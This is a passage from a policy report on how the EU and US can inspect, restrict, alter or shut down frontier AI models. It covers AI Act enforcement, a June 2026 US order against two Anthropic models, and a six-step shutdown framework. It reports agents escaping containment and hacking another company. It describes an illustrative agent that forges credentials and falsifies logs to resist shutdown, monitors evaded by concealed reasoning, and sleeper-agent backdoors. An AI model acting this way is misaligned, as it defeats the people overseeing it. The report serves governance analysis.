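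The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the maximum would be €300 million, or about eight weeks of its EU sales. A developer that cared only about money might pay the fine and keep selling the model. But the Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse, and business customers might avoid a model that the authorities had ordered off the market.

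The new regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. The provision sets no end date for such an order and does not require the Commission to lift it once the danger has gone. A developer might argue that the Commission gave itself this power, since Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

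Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not suspend an order, but a judge can suspend it in urgent cases. The judges can change the amount of a fine but can only uphold or annul a withdrawal order.

A developer can sue only over an act with binding legal effects. This rule decided the Banco Popular case in 2024. A request to withdraw a model should qualify, because a developer that ignores it can be fined, but no court has yet ruled on this.

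### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That extension does not cover models released in 2026.

In the intervening year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed safety practices with developers and pressed for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they help the AI Office assess compliance and help developers understand what it expects. Most of these developers had also signed the EU's code of practice. The AI Office planned to continue the dialogues after August and to use its formal powers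 where talking was not enough. Dialogue is a sensible choice for a small office dealing with new technology, but outsiders cannot see what the office asked for or accepted.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they covered safety, security, copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could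 restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were in talks with the Commission about their models' break-ins (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in November. The AI Office had asked about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

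Those requests became public about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. METR, working under an agreement with OpenAI, had published its investigation in August. The AI Office asked broader questions, but its legal powers had not made it faster than METR.

By early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but Anthropic had offered the agency access to a Mythos model before the AI Office had the power to demand it. Four months is too short to show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings against the company.

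### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may fail for a different reason. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened.

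The Commission could answer in at least two ways. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers is arguably no longer confined to the laboratory. Second, once a model is on the market, its developer must assess and reduce its risks, and an escape during testing is important evidence about those risks. The second answer seems stronger because it does not depend on the test's classification.

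Neither answer clearly covers a model that the developer never sells. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers fall within the Act only if they place a model on the EU market. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally, with the risks that METR's pilot study examined, and the AI Office would have no clear right to inspect it. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the AI Office has the right to test a model before release, when AISI has found it most useful to ask for voluntary access.

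### What one body gains by holding both powers

The AI Office can use the same file and the same specialists from the first question to the final order. A separate decision-maker would have to learn the case from scratch, and in an emergency there may not be time for that.

The AI Office's power to intervene also helps it inspect. A developer that refuses its lawful demand for access risks a fine, whereas a developer can turn AISI away without breaking any law. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily fell short, the AI Office could demand better ones itself, without having to persuade another agency. But the threat of a fine may also make companies less candid. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can yet tell whether the formal requests produced better information.

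The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it has less reason than the FAA had to avoid admitting a mistake. But if a model caused a disaster after a year of compliance dialogues, people would ask why the AI Office had been satisfied with the developer's safeguards.

### A regulator with trade and industrial aims

The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals and promotes European industry. According to a Commission announcement, the AI Office organised a summit in November to encourage the use of AI. The remit of its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, includes innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the Commission invites experts to help make Europe more competitive in the technology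 that the AI Office regulates.

These aims could make the Commission too lenient or too strict. Most frontier developers are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. If the Commission feared retaliation, it might leave a dangerous American model on the market. It might also be too quick to restrict an American model that competes with a European product, or too lenient with the European product.

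Supporters of the present design can point out that the Commission has enforced competition law against powerful companies for decades while pursuing industrial policy. It also fined X despite American objections to the EU's digital rules. An independent agency would not entirely solve the problem. Under the limit on agencies' discretion that the Court of Justice applied to failing banks, the Commission would probably still have to endorse a decision as consequential as withdrawing a widely used model. But an agency could still inspect models independently, since it can test them and publish the results without making policy.

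### Forty people for more than thirty companies

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a Commission answer to a member of the European Parliament that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so the safety unit has little more than one person per company. Many of those companies need far less attention than OpenAI, but supervising even five frontier developers at the Federal Reserve's staffing ratio for the largest banks would take more people than the whole safety unit has. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

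Outside experts can fill part of the gap, and ENISA can help with hacking risks. The Commission must check that the experts it appoints are independent, partly by considering whether they had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Irregular get their access through such contracts. A strict reading would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, but a loose one would let developers' regular contractors judge those same developers for the Commission.

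### If the AI Office does nothing

The scientific panel is the main safeguard against inaction. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the AI Office could not easily dismiss an alert as uninformed. Members cannot work for an AI developer, and they can prepare an alert without the AI Office's permission.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission appoints the members and can dismiss those who break its rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat. Abate, the AI Office's adviser, is also on the Commission's list of panel members. This overlap is awkward because the panel may need to criticise the AI Office, although a single member out of 60 cannot block an alert.

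The panel also cannot make anyone act. According to the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The AI Office must make a decision within two weeks, but it can decide to do nothing.

No other authority can then take over, whereas the EU's resolution board can do so when a large bank is failing. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to act. A lawsuit for failure to act would be hard to win, because the Act lets the Commission choose whether to act. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission, as they did about its staff, but they cannot order an evaluation.

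A second enforcement agency would have to recruit from the same few specialists and require a change in the law. Publishing the panel's alerts, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would be much easier. If the AI Office also had to publish its reasons for not acting, as France's nuclear regulator in effect did when it did not follow its experts' advice, outsiders could judge whether it had a good reason to wait.

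## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department caused Anthropic to take two frontier models offline, about a day after senior officials heard that one of them had a flaw. It did so even though the United States has no equivalent to the European Commission's legal power to withdraw an AI model.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair such weaknesses.

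Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

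Accounts of the notice differ because the government gave it twice, first orally and then in writing. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, a government caller told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, a source at the company told Axios. The formal written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

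Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the order for both models. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

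### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the government's account on social media the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he said a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barriers between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that another official told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

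Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said that someone had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the faults in it, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first caller gave no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)).

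These accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused, and nobody has published a record of the calls, but they are otherwise largely compatible. Anthropic plainly thought the finding was minor, and it did not withdraw the models when first asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that this was "not a real issue" (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Officials may have heard that as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was disputing the facts. The ninety-minute deadline made a misunderstanding more likely. It left very little time to train and test a new filter, so an instruction to fix the model or withdraw it was in practice an instruction to withdraw it.

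### Who had tested what

Almost everything the public knows about the tests of Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how they looked.

| Tester | Timing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Before launch | No objection to release |
| AISI | Before launch | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days |
| Amazon | After launch | A bypass that exposed several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code to exploit one |
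| Anthropic | After Amazon's report | Weaker models, including rivals' models, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code |
| CAISI | After the order | Both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong |

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper, cites Anthropic's own documentation for AISI's result. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned AISI's testing and said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. That claim and AISI's result can both be true if AISI's method was narrower than a universal jailbreak. But someone who read only the statement would have thought the safeguards were stronger than AISI's result justified.

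It is also unclear whether the government approved the launch or only did not object, which is much weaker than approval when an agency has no duty to respond. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had received several notices of the release date and did not object. Another told Reuters that the government had given its approval (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

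No public evidence shows that a government evaluator's finding played a part in the decision to issue the order. Lutnick had AI testers in his own department, at CAISI, but the only publicly known CAISI result dates from after the order and favours Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, may have had more influence. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. According to TechSpot, Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. That would be alarming evidence about the underlying model, but it would not show whether Fable 5's filters kept those abilities from the public, which was what Amazon's report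 concerned.

On paper, the Commerce Department thus held both the power to inspect and the power to intervene. In practice, the finding came from Amazon, a private company that both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and it reached Commerce after a call to the Treasury. Amazon may simply have found something worrying and reported it, but Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that letting unverified corporate claims decide public outcomes is itself a form of capture. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other models and rate its severity before the government chooses a response. These checks need not take long, since Anthropic had already checked by the evening of the order that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

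### The "is informed" letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence for export. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China, and that they often precede a public rule.

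Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries.

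Lawyers disagree most about whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on remote servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

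The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

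Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a better argument for the government, that an answer can itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. Unlike the weights, the answer reaches the user. But the argument covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

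A few days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether it was lawful.

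### Judging the order by five requirements

Whether or not the order was lawful, it can be judged by five requirements: a stated standard, a finding based on evidence, a proportionate first step, equal treatment of similar models, and review.

Officials published no standard. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not specify how large the risk, or how weak a filter, had to be to justify the order. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Developers learned of this rough rule from a news report after the order. According to press accounts, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic and CNAS have since each proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak. Both sets include how much the jailbreak adds to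 what attackers can already do. Amazon's technique would rate low on that criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

The evidence behind the order remains secret. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her, so her review is not neutral, but no official has published a rebuttal. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked Lutnick which technical evaluations supported the order and who had carried them out (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required by law for controls on emerging technology.

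Whether the order was a proportionate first step depends partly on whose account is right. If Amodei refused a reasonable request to repair the filter, the government had at least tried a milder step first. Even so, the order was far broader than the flaw. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had no need to bypass Fable 5's filters. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

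An earlier dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive a Mythos model, then disclosed that about 50 more had access. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. White House officials told Axios that they had threatened export controls over that company's access weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off the access without any such threat. Foreign access was therefore a second concern, which is consistent with Lutnick's decision to release Mythos 5 first, to selected partners. Because one order combined both concerns, it was hard to tell which remedy would be enough.

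Commerce sent no similar letter to another developer at the time. Officials said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, while Anthropic replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and others could do everything shown in Amazon's report. The officials were referring to the most the underlying model could do, and Anthropic to what the jailbreak had unlocked. The government could have defended treating Anthropic differently by publishing a comparison of the models. Without one, people suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied this. OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks later when, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

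The order had no end date and set no conditions for lifting it. Lutnick wrote that it applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. To get the order lifted, Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had imposed it. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he reserved the right to adjust the restrictions again, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports. On 30 June he cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but it was not clear why the government had changed its mind (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Independent review was also weak, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger has to argue that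 the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Still, 18 days is short compared with most emergency measures that American presidents have declared. Pressure on both sides explains this more than any rule does, and a company with fewer customers and less political attention might have waited much longer.

### The case for acting quickly

Officials had a reasonable defence. A credible company had told them that the public could access hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. If that was true, each day of delay gave attackers another day to use the model. No statute let officials order a stronger filter or a two-week pause, so they used a power that could take effect the same evening. "Our hands were tied," a White House official told Axios. Just Security's analysis, though critical of the secrecy, concedes that Commerce may have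 no option but one-off private letters unless the government adopts broader safety rules.

The order also led Anthropic to build a stronger filter and to promise the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Evaluators who depend on voluntary access rarely get this much. A developer that has just lost its best products for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate, so in this case the power to intervene strengthened inspection.

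Haste is a weaker explanation than it first appears, however. The government knew about the launch in advance and had a chance to test the safeguards. Officials had been discussing export controls for weeks, so they did not improvise that choice in a day. Urgency on 12 June is also a poor reason for not having published the finding and the standard by the end of the month, when the immediate danger had passed.

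The order also harmed security. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and organisations in allied countries lost a tool they were using to find weaknesses in their own systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government. Amazon's part in the affair could have a similar effect, because a developer that lets another company test its model now knows the results may reach a cabinet secretary.

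### Voluntary tests and an unpublished framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government evaluations of frontier models. Developers could share a model for a 30-day review before release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. The executive order disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. But several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new arrangement. Officials later accused the company of failing to honour the arrangement, although Anthropic had given the government a chance to test the model.

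The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, argues that the result is "a licensing system in disguise", and in some ways worse than an open one. A licensing agency created by Congress would have to give reasons, apply a known test and allow appeals. Cato predicts that companies which decline the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The June episode suggests a different problem, since Anthropic took part in testing and the order still took two of its models offline. Developers value a licence mainly because it assures them that a product which has passed may stay on sale, and the voluntary system did not provide that assurance.

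By October the administration had written a framework for these evaluations but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without an answer to the last question, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework had anything to do with AISI's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1.

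No published rule makes it illegal to release a model without approval, so "licensing" is too strong a word if it means that such a release is illegal. Developers planning a launch still face practical pressure, because Commerce has used an "is informed" letter once and has never disclaimed the power to do so again. One person familiar with the June order predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

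### A request to pause research

The government can also intervene without an order. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and the companies had told the government about them.

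The two companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

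A request has some advantages over the June order. It is quick and can be narrow, and a company that thinks it is mistaken can offer something else, as these two apparently did. But a request meets the five requirements even less well. The agency need not state a standard or publish a finding, and the public learned of this request from a newspaper. If a company quietly complies, a court has nothing to review.

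The NSA also has conflicting interests. It protects American systems, so it has a reason to get weaknesses repaired quickly, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. The companies volunteered what they had found and were reportedly asked to stop looking. If developers come to expect that response, some may tell the government less, or tell it later.

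## Restricting, changing and shutting down a model in practice

After a government orders or requests an intervention, somebody has to find the right accounts, servers or copies of the model and change them, which can take anything from minutes to months.

### What each order requires

A developer has to know who its users are to limit who may use a model. It can close an account within minutes, but an account typically records an email address and a payment card, which are poor evidence of nationality or profession. Anthropic cut off every customer in June 2026 because it could not tell which of them were foreign. Many people also use a model through another company's product, and then only that company knows who they are. A developer ordered to serve only hospitals, for example, would need to have a verified list of hospitals already, and everyone else would lose access completely. If the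 developer were instead ordered to ban a particular criminal, that person might open another account.

Tightening a filter spreads the disruption more thinly across users. The filter is often a smaller AI model that gives each prompt or answer a risk score, so a developer can block more requests within minutes by lowering the score that triggers a block. Teaching the filter to recognise a new trick takes longer, because the developer has to collect examples, train on them and check what else the filter now blocks. Because malicious requests are rare, the filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Among honest users, security staff would probably be blocked most often, since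 their requests look most like an attacker's.

Returning to an earlier version works well when an update caused the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. A developer can do this only if it has kept the old version in working order, and businesses that adapted their software to the new version may have to adapt it again. The older version may also be worse in some respects. For example, going back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would remove some dangerous hacking ability, but the older model is easier to jailbreak.

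Retraining is slower and less predictable. It requires the weights, suitable data and computing power, so normally only the developer can retrain a served model. A narrow change can also affect unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. An authority that ordered one repair could therefore cause a fault elsewhere, and customers might notice only that their software was behaving differently.

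These measures may not reach a copy that runs on a customer's own systems. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for US national security agencies, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy once the government is using it. Anthropic can only train a new model and offer it as a replacement.

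To switch a model off, the developer needs a list of everywhere it is running. Powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI rebuilt its response system around an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning. The company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would be fast enough to stop a spreading attack, but the monitor can miss an agent whose written reasoning does not reveal its plans, and a false alarm could stop useful work.

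A sudden stop is hardest on customers who do not know how much they depend on the model. On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The following Monday, the health department told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of that week, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do so. An authority could reduce this disruption by requiring developers to keep a list of customers for whom a sudden loss would be dangerous, and by giving those customers longer to switch.

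### Six steps toward pulling the plug

All of these orders are much harder to carry out if the developer refuses or has lost control of the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system that has escaped human control in the United States.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
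|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the business running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer does not control |
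| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection spoils the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

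The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents can evade monitoring in tests, and cases where agents have used credentials their operators did not know about. They also warn against treating the failures as independent. A capable system could make several steps fail together by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown, feeding them false records and taking over the software that would carry out the order.

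They illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments from them. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm falsified logs. The original developer cannot shut it down, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted model or the machines running it. The case is serious enough to justify cutting power to one building, but not so catastrophic that officials would ignore the law.

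Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly in such a case. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order. Officials would first have to find the building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous than the giant data centres where developers train their models.

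Cutting off one customer's electricity is legally difficult, partly because emergency powers over electricity are meant to maintain supply. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used a power designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Using an emergency power to cut off one customer would be new, and the customer could contest it in court.

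Even a lawful cut to a data centre's grid power might not stop the machines, because data centres switch to batteries and generators when the grid supply falters, and many hold enough fuel for a day or more. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centres took 3 gigawatts of demand off the PJM grid, which serves Virginia and other eastern states, within seconds. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the department told East Coast data centres to run on their generators. An order to the data centre's operator is therefore more promising than an order to the utility, because the operator can also turn off the generators.

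Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this would help much against an agent that can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can find it. In a November 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer examined last resorts against an AI that had spread widely, and found serious limits to all of them. Shutting down the internet, for example, would disrupt essential services and probably still leave some routes open. The best chance of stopping such a system is at the first three steps, before it spreads, so the developer's own preparations matter more than any power over the grid.

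### Why altering a model is a different power

A shutdown is hard to hide because users notice within minutes, and they can complain, sue or switch to another model. The developer still has the weights and can usually start serving the model again, but that does not restore the business a customer lost in the meantime.

An alteration can go unnoticed while millions of people rely on the model. A changed model might favour one party's account of a political dispute, or leave weaknesses in the software it writes for particular companies. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude, and xAI called it unauthorised.

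A more careful change could be much harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluator who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Stopping a model can also be an abuse of power, while many changes to models are ordinary repairs. Shortly before an election, for example, a government could switch off a model that its critics depend on, and turning it on again afterwards would not undo the damage. But the victims of an abusive stop would notice it, whereas a hidden change can keep serving whoever ordered it for years.

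An authority often does not need the power to alter models. It could order a developer to keep a model out of use until the model no longer helps with a certain kind of attack, and let the developer decide how to achieve that. Independent evaluators would then check the result. Because the authority would not have to specify a change to the weights, it would have less opportunity to slip in one that served its own interests.

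### The risk of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why control over a model's loyalties could matter far more than control over ordinary software. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly make an institution's AI systems loyal to themselves. A small group could give a system loyalties hidden from its users. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The first two involve shaping what a model does and for whom, so an official with a secret power to order changes to models would be well placed to bring them about.

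One objection is that the argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy and hacking, and on institutions handing over their work to it. Models have become much better at hacking, but armies and ministries still rely on people to do their work. Institutions could also deliberately keep people in the most sensitive roles, although they would then work somewhat more slowly.

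Another objection is that a plot of this kind would be hard to keep secret. Training a frontier model involves many employees and leaves many records, and rival developers could test the result. This is reassuring as long as people do most of the work, but as developers hand more of it to AI, fewer employees would need to know about the plot.

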